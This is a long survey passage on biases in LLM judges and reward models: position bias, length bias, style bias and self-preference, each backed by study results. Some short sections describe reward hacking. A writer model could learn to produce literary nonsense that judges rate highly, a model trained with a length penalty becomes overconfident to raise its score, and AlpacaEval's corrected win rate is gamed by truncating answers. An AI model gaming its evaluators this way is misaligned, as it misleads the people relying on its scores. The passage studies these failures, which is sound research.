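All twelve judges date from 2024 or 2025, and three are small models that often failed to return a usable verdict. The averages therefore exaggerate the problem for strong judges. The five judges that best matched the annotators kept 81% of their verdicts on average across all criteria, while the other seven kept 53%. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86.8%, and both showed almost no preference for either slot. GPT-5 kept 83.2% and slightly preferred the second slot.

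Newer models do not always have less position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on the chatbot answers that Zheng and colleagues had collected, and measured how far each judge's share of first-slot wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, both released in early 2026. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the largest gap, 19.2 points, even though it almost always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again. Norman and colleagues had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, which may have affected the results.

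Position bias can be much worse on fiction. LechMazur (2026) posted a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. Among pairs where a judge made a definite choice in both orders, the median judge changed its winner 45% of the time. GPT-5.4, at a high setting, was the worst at 66%. Under the slot model, a possible explanation is that two versions of one story are so close that even a modest slot bonus can decide the verdict. A judge that is reliable on answers from different chatbots may therefore be unreliable on drafts from the same writer. This matters for training, where a judge often chooses between several attempts by one model.

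The direction and size of a model's position bias can also vary between studies. GPT-4o-mini leaned toward the first slot in Mikhailov and colleagues' study, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the model favored the second when comparing summaries. It chose the second slot in both orders 273 times and the first slot only 27 times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and 1, although Norman and colleagues found a gap of only 4.1 points for the same model. Researchers therefore have to measure the bias with the prompt and kind of writing the judge will be given.

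Giving the judge two identical texts is not an adequate check for position bias. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) did this with judges that had shown large order effects, and the judges called every pair a tie. Order had affected their verdicts only when one of the two texts contained what looked like citations.

Position bias can also lead a judge to choose a flawed text even when it is able to find the flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a machine-learning research design with a copy containing a planted flaw, and they often chose the sound design in one order but the flawed one in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that checked it. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 76%, so these correct choices weren't usually lucky guesses.

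### The order of the score options

Even a judge that scores one story at a time may have to choose from a list, because many rubrics describe what earns each score from 1 to 5. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated this choice as a multiple-choice question and tested whether an option's place in the list affected how often judges picked it.

When scores are listed in the usual order, from 1 to 5, a judge that often gives a 5 might be generous or might favor the last line. Xu and colleagues separated these explanations by listing the scores in ten orders. For each starting score, one order ran upward and one ran downward, wrapping around at the end of the scale, as in 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. Every score appeared on every line exactly twice, so a judge with no position bias would pick each line 20% of the time across the ten orders, however generous it was.

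Gemma-3-27B picked the last line 29% of the time when scoring stories and 31% when scoring news summaries. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, picking the first line 26% of the time for stories and 28% for summaries. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias.

Asking the judge several times with the options in different orders and averaging the scores reduces position bias. Ten readings in different orders raised Gemma-3-27B's correlation with human ratings of stories by 0.07 compared with ten readings in the usual order. The smaller Gemma-3-12B was also biased but showed no detectable gain on stories. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Across the judges and both kinds of text, three balanced orders gave 70% of the benefit of ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, because a judge without randomness mostly repeats its scores. Telling the judge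 to ignore the order had almost no effect.

When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion up or down the list could also change its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

These shifts matter most when the scores decide which text wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four texts per prompt, once using scores from the usual option order and once using scores averaged over the ten orders. The top text changed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the kind of text. It changed often even for GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the changes probably reflect near-ties between texts rather than a preference for a particular line.

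### What the remedies cost

For pairs, the remedy that takes the least computation is to choose the order at random and ask once. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomizes the order for every judgment, although its judges had only a small bias. They ranked five answers at a time, and the answer in each position was ranked best between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without bias. Over thousands of comparisons, random order keeps position bias from systematically favoring either side. But each verdict is still biased toward a slot, so this remedy is better for comparing two chatbots' overall win rates than for choosing between two particular stories.

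A fixed order is riskiest when it puts the better answer in the same slot every time. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a widely used collection of test pairs, always lists the better answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score, so they shuffled the answers within each pair.

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results doubles the number of calls. If the judge gives probabilities, or many verdicts per order, a faint preference can survive, as the 57% did in the first example. If it gives one verdict per order, a changed winner simply becomes half a win for each text. Awuni and colleagues handled their pairs this way, so more than half of the results showed no preference. Suppose that one chatbot won 70% of the remaining 44.6%. Its overall win rate would be

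$$0.446 \times 0.70 + 0.554 \times 0.50 \approx 0.59$$

The chatbot's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 9. The half-wins are fair to both sides, but they discard any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

Another option is to call every disagreement between the two orders a tie. This also takes two calls, and it can leave few pairs with a winner. In *WARP* (2026), a paper on representing the opinions of a population, the tie rate was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 and between 63% and 71% for DeepSeek v3.2. If researchers then drop the ties, they keep mostly the pairs on which the judge had a strong preference, which are probably the easier ones, so the judge's agreement with readers will look better than it would on the full set. In training, the writer model can't learn a preference from a tied pair, and the pairs lost this way are mostly the close ones.

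Cai and colleagues instead estimate the slot bonus and subtract it. This doesn't require swapping every pair. Their estimates stayed stable when only 5% of the comparisons used the reverse order. In principle, the bonus can be found with no swaps at all. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and let each text have a score s. The three log-odds add up to

$$(s_A - s_B + b) + (s_B - s_C + b) + (s_C - s_A + b) = 3b$$

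The scores cancel, leaving three times the bonus. The method assumes that each text has a single score and that the bonus is the same for every pair, but the citation results suggest that the bonus can vary between pairs. The method also needs enough verdicts to estimate probabilities, so it is better suited to ranking chatbots than to judging one pair of stories.

### Consistent judges with poor taste

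Even a perfect correction only recovers d, the judge's own preference, which may be a bad one. A judge that always chose the longer story would pass every swap test, and ten of the twelve judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

Of the twelve judges, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent, but Qwen3-32B best matched the annotators on overall quality. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87.4% of its verdicts after a swap, compared with 68.1% for Qwen3-32B. On a measure of agreement with the annotators that gives equal weight to wins for A, wins for B and ties, Qwen3-32B scored 51.0 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47.7.

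## Length and verbosity bias

A swap test can't reveal a preference for longer texts, and that preference isn't always a mistake. Suppose a 300-word blog post about Hawaii grows to 450 words. If the new words give the ferry fare and name a beach with shade, the post has more content. If they describe the same sunset three more times, they are padding, which is a fault in the writing. A judge is biased if it scores the padded post higher because it is longer.

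Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor longer texts more than the chosen readers would, given their content. Verbosity bias is the part of length bias that rewards words that add no content. A judge can have length bias without verbosity bias. For example, a judge of travel writing might give no credit for repeated descriptions of sunsets but give more credit for a ferry fare than the readers would.

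It can be hard to tell whether extra words add anything. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used a language model to make short answers wordier. One short answer was that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version is clumsy ("enhanced cardiovascular system functionality"), but it also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions jogging and cycling. A reader who wanted to know how much to exercise would have good reason to prefer it.

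### Padding a text on purpose

The most direct test is to lengthen a text without adding content and see whether the judge chooses the longer version. In *Judging the Judges* (not the 2024 paper on position bias with the same title), Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand each of 50 answers to about 2.8 times its length without introducing new facts. Five judges compared the two versions, with ties allowed. A judge's score is the share of pairs where it chose the longer version minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

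Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, so all three leaned toward the padded version. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter version at −0.12. Claude's score amounts to a difference of only six pairs, which could easily be chance unless it rated most of the other pairs as ties.

Soumik also took 25 thorough answers and cut a copy of each to about 40% of its length. The judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply dislike long answers. The result is less informative about the other three judges, because a judge that only counted words would also have chosen the complete answer every time. Soumik concludes that those three favor length regardless of quality, but showing that would require pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

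Zhou and colleagues used such pairs from JudgeBiasBench to measure sensitivity, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30.5% for o4-mini, although both had judged about 89% of the original pairs correctly. It was 73.8% for Auto-J, an older model trained specifically for judging, and between 12.5% and 38.2% for reward models.

These figures may be too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked the rewritten replies, and only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed, the fewest for any bias. Some of the removed pairs probably had real changes in quality, or Gemini had never agreed with the annotators on them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to favor padded replies in Soumik's test, so it may also have removed pairs on which length had the strongest effect.

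### Comparing judges with readers

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs to compare their judge models with readers. They also rewrote each wordy answer back into a short one and compared the two, so that both texts had been through a rewriting model. The judge models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Of the five features tested, length and vagueness produced the largest gaps between the judge models and the majority of readers.

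Mikhailov and colleagues used the ordinary chatbot answers from their study of position bias, without artificial padding, and measured how often judges and annotators chose the longer one. Averaged over all criteria and languages, the judges did so in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. Measured from 50%, the annotators' lean toward longer answers was about two-thirds as large as the judges'.

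GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, choosing the longer answer 11.3 percentage points more often than the annotators did. Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B chose it less often than the annotators, by 2.0 and 1.9 points. Those two small models often failed to return a usable verdict, so their results are weak evidence that some judges prefer shorter answers. Among the nine judges that returned verdicts reliably, the gap ranged from 2.2 to 11.3 points and averaged 6.5.

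The clearest sign of bias comes from pairs that annotators called ties. When a judge picked a winner in one of these pairs, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Each pair had only one annotator, so some ties may hide a slight preference, but there is no obvious reason for the longer answer to win so often.

The gap on overall quality was almost zero (−0.2 points) when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%, but 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Answers that differ so much in length usually differ in content too, so the 9.1 points can't all be attributed to a preference for length.

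Whether a judge appears biased toward length also depends on the human readers it is compared with. In Hindi, annotators chose the longer answer 77.0% of the time and judges 74.2%. In English, annotators chose it 53.9% of the time and judges 61.4%. Relative to the annotators, the judges therefore had a length bias only in English, even though they chose the longer answer more often in Hindi.

Three models took part in both Soumik's padding test and this comparison with annotators:

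| Judge | Score on padded answers (Soumik) | Choice of longer answers relative to annotators (Mikhailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +6.6 points |

The two tests disagree about Gemini and Claude. Perhaps ordinary answers contain little pure padding, so Gemini's preference for it rarely affects the results, while Claude scores extra content higher than the annotators do. This explanation is tentative because the prompts and languages also differed. Still, a judge that passes a padding test may have a length bias on ordinary answers.

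### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval, a test of chatbots, shows how much length can affect a published score. A judge model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only what they told this model about length. It scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

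One remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. This wastes many pairs, and a chatbot that always writes more than the baseline may have hardly any usable ones. Dubois and colleagues instead used a regression to estimate how much of each win was due to length:

$$\log\frac{P(m \text{ wins})}{1-P(m \text{ wins})} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

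The left side is the log-odds that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x. The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models. L is the length of an answer, σ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. The tanh flattens out, so going from 500 extra words to 1,000 matters less than going from none to 500.

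To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term. They convert the remaining log-odds into a probability for each instruction and average those probabilities.

For a single comparison, suppose the raw win rate is 60%. Its log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. If the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ is 0.39, length contributes 0.39 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.30. Subtracting it leaves 0.105, so the controlled rate is

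$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.105}} \approx 0.53$$

The correction made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. When the baseline's instructions about length changed, its score now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

The ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the correction removed a preference that the voters didn't share, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

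The corrected score can still be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters but left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the short length of the answers and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ brought it down to 12.2%. A less extreme method is to tell a model how long its answers should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that this moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

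### When the longer answer is better

The correction treats any advantage due to length as undeserved. Suppose two chatbots both beat the baseline 60% of the time and write longer answers. One repeats itself, while the other adds an example that readers find useful. If both win most often when their answers are longest, the regression may attribute 0.30 to length in each case and give both a controlled rate of 53%. That is a fair score for the chatbot that repeats itself, if readers don't care about the repetition. But the other chatbot deserved its 60%, so the correction has removed credit for real quality.

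Length bias may be common. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates the amount of information in an answer from qualities that don't depend on length. According to the summary in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. But more information isn't always better, since someone who asked for one restaurant recommendation may not want ten.

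The regression also needs both short and long answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a model whose answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters during training. If nearly all its answers are longer than the baseline's, its length-controlled win rate is extrapolated to answers of a length it seldom writes.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers were the same length is a simplification. The raw and length-controlled win rates are most useful together, because a large difference between them is a reason to read the longer answers and judge whether the extra words are worth having.

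### How judges learn to favor length

Reward models learn from people's choices, and people tend to choose longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces this tendency through training on three sets of paired answers. Human annotators chose between the answers in one set, and upvotes from a website ranked them in another. In the third, a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply.

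| Training data | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Writer's average length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human choices | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens |
| Dialogue, replies written to order | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens |

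For general questions, the annotators only slightly favored longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Its accuracy was less than six points better than always choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' confidence stayed low on most pairs. The pairs they learned easily were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, so they came to rely on length. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

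After training against these scores, the writer models gave longer answers. To see whether the answers had also improved in other ways, the researchers grouped them by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared scores before and after training within each group. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained for general questions, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. Like the regression, this method doesn't count improvements that take more words.

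Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. The model trained this way beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on general questions, 59% on technical ones and 64% on dialogue. Training with the reward model had produced win rates of 58%, 58% and 63%. Models also judged these comparisons, and they may have favored longer answers themselves.

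Length can't be the whole explanation, though. For general questions, the longest of eight answers from the original writer averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. Answers from the writer trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the original model discouraged repetition, so the writer had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

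### Removing the bias, and what can replace it

One remedy is to balance the reward model's training data so that long and short answers win equally often. For technical questions, Singhal and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated the reward model's correlation with length. The language model trained with it gave shorter answers than before training, and these beat answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. For general questions, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so without balancing it had apparently learned little except length. In dialogue, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

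Another remedy is to subtract points for length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this on a small Llama model, deducting 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained the model without the penalty. They think the model learned to raise its score by sounding more certain because it could no longer do so by writing more.

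This failure is easy to miss because the judge may look fixed on ordinary test pairs. The new problem appears only in texts a writer produces after training against the judge. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published attempts to reduce biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

### Newer judges and reward models

Some reward models have improved. In Zhou and colleagues' test, length changed 22.2% of correct verdicts for an earlier Skywork reward model and 15.5% for its successor, which uses the same underlying Llama model. They attribute the improvement to larger and better training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found correlations between score and length, 0.27 for a Skywork model and 0.37 for an AllenAI model. These correlations don't prove a bias, since the longer answers may have been better. The paper's length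 correction, which was developed on other data, raised the AllenAI model's correlation to 0.44.

Judges of spoken replies also tend to favor longer ones. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a bias toward longer replies of 17.3% for judge models and 12.9% for people. In *AudioJudge* (2025), judge models tended to choose the longer reply when people had called a tie, but this hardly affected the ranking of chatbots, since ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no chatbot benefited consistently. This result is less reassuring for training, where the model being trained can learn to produce longer replies.

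A few results suggest a preference for brevity. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly that way in the padding test, and GPT-5 chose the longer English answer 4.4 points less often than Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators. But in Spanish it chose the longer answer 12.4 points more often than the annotators. A fixed penalty for length would therefore reduce GPT-5's bias in Spanish but make it undervalue longer English answers even more. These tests included no judge newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, so they don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same problem.

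### Length in timed school essays

Length is most defensible as a signal of quality in a timed school essay. Every student has the same question and the same 40 minutes, so writing a long essay takes fluency and something to say. A student who stops after 120 words has probably not developed an argument. Padding also uses time the student could have spent on a better point.

Even so, length can predict marks when examiners don't reward it. Suppose the quality of an essay's content correlates at 0.8 with its mark and 0.75 with its length. If examiners reward only content, length will still correlate with the marks at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A program that only counted words would then match the marks better than the freshman-essay readers of 1961 typically matched one another, although it couldn't assess content at all.

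An examiner who reads an essay can judge its content directly and does not need to count the words as well. Rewarding length would penalize students who make the same argument in fewer words or who write slowly by hand. It would also encourage teachers to train students to fill pages, which would weaken the link between length and ability that made length a useful signal.

The examiners may have taken the same shortcut, especially if they were tired or in a hurry. A judge model trained on their marks would learn it too, and its agreement with them would look like good judgment. Researchers could check by asking other readers to compare the content of the essays point by point. If longer essays received higher marks than shorter ones with equally good content, the examiners were rewarding length.

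A language model can add 500 words in seconds, so the length of its answer isn't evidence of effort or knowledge in the way that the length of a timed essay might be.

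## Style bias and the preference for familiar writing

Style is harder to hold constant than length because, in a story, it is part of what readers are judging. A researcher can control for length by comparing texts with the same number of words. If two chatbots both answer that 0.9 is larger than 0.11, a grader can also ignore the bold type in one reply and the hesitant tone of the other. But Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same dull anecdote about a bus passenger 99 times, for example as a dream, as a sonnet and in Cockney, so a reader who ignored style would have almost nothing to compare.

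In creative writing, style bias can only mean a departure from the taste of particular readers, so a judge's preference rate alone doesn't establish it. Suppose a researcher writes a plain and an ornate version of each of 100 scenes. Trained writers prefer the ornate version of 30 scenes, lay readers of 50, and a judge model of 60. The judge's bias toward ornate writing is 30 percentage points relative to the trained writers but only 10 relative to the lay readers.

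### Formatting and confident tone

Formatting is the easiest aspect of style to test, because a researcher can usually remove it without changing a word. Whether formatting helps depends on the request. Numbered steps help someone who wants to clean a showerhead, but they would spoil most short stories.

Formatting is one of the features that Zhou and colleagues planted in JudgeBiasBench. If a judge switches to the worse reply when only that reply has attractive formatting, the formatting outweighed the difference in quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested lists and jargon in their rewritten answers, and their judge models differed less from most readers on these two features than on length and vagueness.

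Both tests used chatbot answers. To run a similar test on stories, a researcher would also need readers to choose between versions of the same story with and without features such as italics or section breaks.

JudgeBiasBench uses the same method to test whether judges prefer a confident tone. Training can also reveal this preference, as when Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a model overconfident.

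A judge that has learned to penalize confident answers might mark down a good narrator in fiction. A confident tone in a factual answer is useful only if the writer is right, but in fiction the confidence may belong to a character, and a narrator who is completely sure of something false can be the best thing in a story.

### Ornate diction and literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether GPT models could tell literary writing from text that only sounds literary. AFP described the experiments in March 2026 in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published in The Star. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and noticing a surveillance camera. He then altered them in increasingly far-fetched ways, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical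 jargon. He asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10, and repeated the tests many times.

The most extreme versions hardly made sense. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with photons whispering prayers. Models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently gave such nonsense high ratings, even with reasoning turned on.

The original three sentences are flat, so a judge could reasonably prefer a version with a little atmosphere. The evidence of bias comes from the extreme versions, which still get high ratings even though the added words have destroyed their meaning. Even those ratings may depend on the prompt. A model asked to rate the "literary quality" of a fragment may treat it as part of an experimental poem. A high rating would be harder to excuse if the prompt had asked for the opening of a thriller.

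Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower a model's assessment of it, so the problem isn't limited to fiction. A writer model trained against such a judge could learn to produce the nonsense, which would be reward hacking.

After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. The model might also have learned the phrases from Heilig's publication. Either way, the old phrases are no longer a fair test, and researchers need new nonsense phrases for each new model.

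Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved, agreed that the effect can bypass a model's judgment but doubted that humans are very different. He thinks almost all forms of reasoning have blind spots.

People may not share this blind spot about writing, though they surely have others. The lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study valued writing that was easy to follow, so they would probably not have liked the cryptographic hash. Their weakness, if it is one, seems to be for smooth and familiar writing. In another example, *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) paired ten winning stories from a flash-fiction website with GPT-4o stories written from the same premises. Readers who did not know where the stories came from recognized the GPT-4o ones as kitschy, even when they liked them better.

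Giving Heilig's texts to human readers would directly test whether the models have a style bias relative to those readers. If the readers also rated the nonsense highly, the models would have no such bias, although both might be poor judges.

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) made five passages by canonical authors plainer and had a reasoning model score them before and after each change. Simpler vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average, while a more generic voice lowered it by 2.34 and a simpler structure by 2.78. All the changes together lowered it by 5.64.

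Ornate words were therefore not necessary for a high score. This doesn't contradict Heilig's result. Moëll mainly tested DeepSeek models, and grand words could raise a judge's score for a weak text even if removing them doesn't lower its score for a strong one. The model may also have recognized the famous passages in simpler words.

### Finding good and bad phrases

A judge that gives one score to a whole story may be right for the wrong reasons. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models notice the same phrases as expert readers. They hired 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by language models. The researchers had highlighted about half of each passage. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, whether it fitted the context and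 whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

Unusual wording was a poor guide to creativity. Saakyan and colleagues measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in the data used to train language models. The writers judged about 91% of the rarest quarter not to be creative. For example, GPT-5 described someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a very unusual phrase that did not fit its context. By contrast, "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses common words, and one writer found it a creative way to show emotional distance.

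Five frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then had to find the novel expressions and the badly used ones (those that did not fit the context). Saakyan and colleagues scored their lists with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{2 \times \text{matches} + \text{false finds} + \text{misses}}$$

Suppose the writers marked 15 expressions and a model lists 10, of which 5 match. The other 5 are false finds, and the model misses 10 of the marked expressions, so its F1 is 10/25, or 40 on a scale of 100.

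GPT-5 scored 41.3 at finding novel expressions and 13.5 at finding badly used ones, while random picks scored 9.6 and 2.3. The other frontier models did about as well. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that judge models cannot yet reliably find faults in writing.

But the low score for faults may reflect the task as much as the models. The writers could add creative expressions from the unhighlighted half of the passage, but the study describes no such option for faults. A model that found a real fault in that half would have lost points for it.

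The writers also agreed with one another less than the published figures suggest. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 for whether an expression fitted its context, using a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. The writers marked only about 8% of expressions as faulty. If two writers each marked 8% at random, they would still agree most of the time, because both would leave most expressions unmarked:

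$$0.92^2 + 0.08^2 \approx 0.85, \qquad \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.70$$

The reported 0.72 is barely higher than random marking would give. For novelty, where the writers marked 7% of expressions, random marking would give 0.74, and the reported figure is 0.78. The writers apparently agreed about which expressions to mark only slightly more than they would have by chance, so no model could have matched all of them. A better benchmark for GPT-5 would be the F1 score of one writer tested against the others.

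GPT-5's findings helped predict which texts people would prefer. When trained writers chose between a human and an AI imitation of a famous author, they tended to prefer the text in which GPT-5 had found more novel expressions, but the number of faults it found had no detectable relation to their choices. Ordinary chatbot users tended to prefer the text with fewer of these faults. GPT-5's criteria for faults may therefore be closer to those of ordinary users than to those of trained writers.

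### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favor its own text, or text by related models, more than the text's quality deserves. Measuring it requires comparing the model's choices with those of readers who don't know who wrote each text, since a model may pick its own text often because it writes well. Suppose a model picks its own story in 65% of comparisons. If the readers also pick its stories 65% of the time, it shows no self-preference relative to them. If they pick its stories 50% of the time, it has a self-preference of 15 percentage points relative to them.

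Several studies have tested whether judges favor their own answers after accounting for answer quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) tested nine judges, using expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers as the measure of quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave systematically higher scores to their own answers and to those of other models from the same family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used reference judgments and found that one model's apparent self-preference might come from better answers. It also found that larger Qwen2.5 models favored their own answers less than smaller ones did.

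Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models without using human ratings as the standard:

1. Each model answered the same 100 requests.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity.
3. If two answers to a request had average scores within 0.25 points of each other, the researchers treated them as equal in quality.
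4. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equally good answers by other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.
5. For a baseline, the model compared pairs of equally good answers that were both by other models. The researchers named one of the two as the target and counted how often the model chose it both times.

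A model's self-preference is the first percentage minus the second.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target in the baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

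Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had no significant preference. Some of the 20 were too weak as judges for their preferences to mean much. When one answer was clearly better, seven models picked it less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to guessing. Of the 13 more capable judges, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

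Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general preferences about style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The target in the baseline can be either of the two answers, so a judge with consistent verdicts will choose it about half the time, whatever style it prefers. Suppose a judge strongly prefers bullet points and always uses them, while its rivals never do. It would always choose its own answer and have a self-preference of about 50 points, even if it would favor another model's bullet points just as much. The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but a model with a self-preference of +30 points may still choose its own answers because it prefers their style.

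The results also depend on how GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which answers were equal in quality. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and they agreed with the models on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. That is fairly good, since the researchers deliberately chose close cases. But most of the requests were for practical information, explanations and other everyday text, so the result might not hold for stories. The study's separate results for text generation don't settle this because they are inconsistent. For Gemma-3-27B, one set of figures gives −12 points and another gives +11.7.

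Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported the study as evidence that smarter models may be more biased. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar but found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. A safer conclusion is that we can't tell from a model's general ability whether it will judge its own work fairly. The improvement in larger Qwen2.5 models is compatible with this, since those results compare sizes within one family, while Yang and colleagues compared models from many developers.

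### Why a judge might favor its own text

Language models may favor their own writing partly because they recognize it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models can identify text they wrote and tend to prefer it.

Another is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Perplexity summarizes how surprising a text of n words is to the model:

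$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

A text's perplexity is 4 if the model gave every word a probability of 25%, and 20 if it gave every word 5%. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity because the model mostly picks words to which it assigns a high probability. According to Tech Times, the judge may therefore give a higher score to text that seems fluent and expected. This explanation comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), which had eight models compare chatbot replies to questions from real users.

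A judge might favor its own writing because it recognizes the work as its own or because the text is familiar. Only in the second case should it also favor equally predictable text by someone else. For fiction, familiarity would be the more worrying cause, since it would count against any writer with an unusual voice, human or machine.

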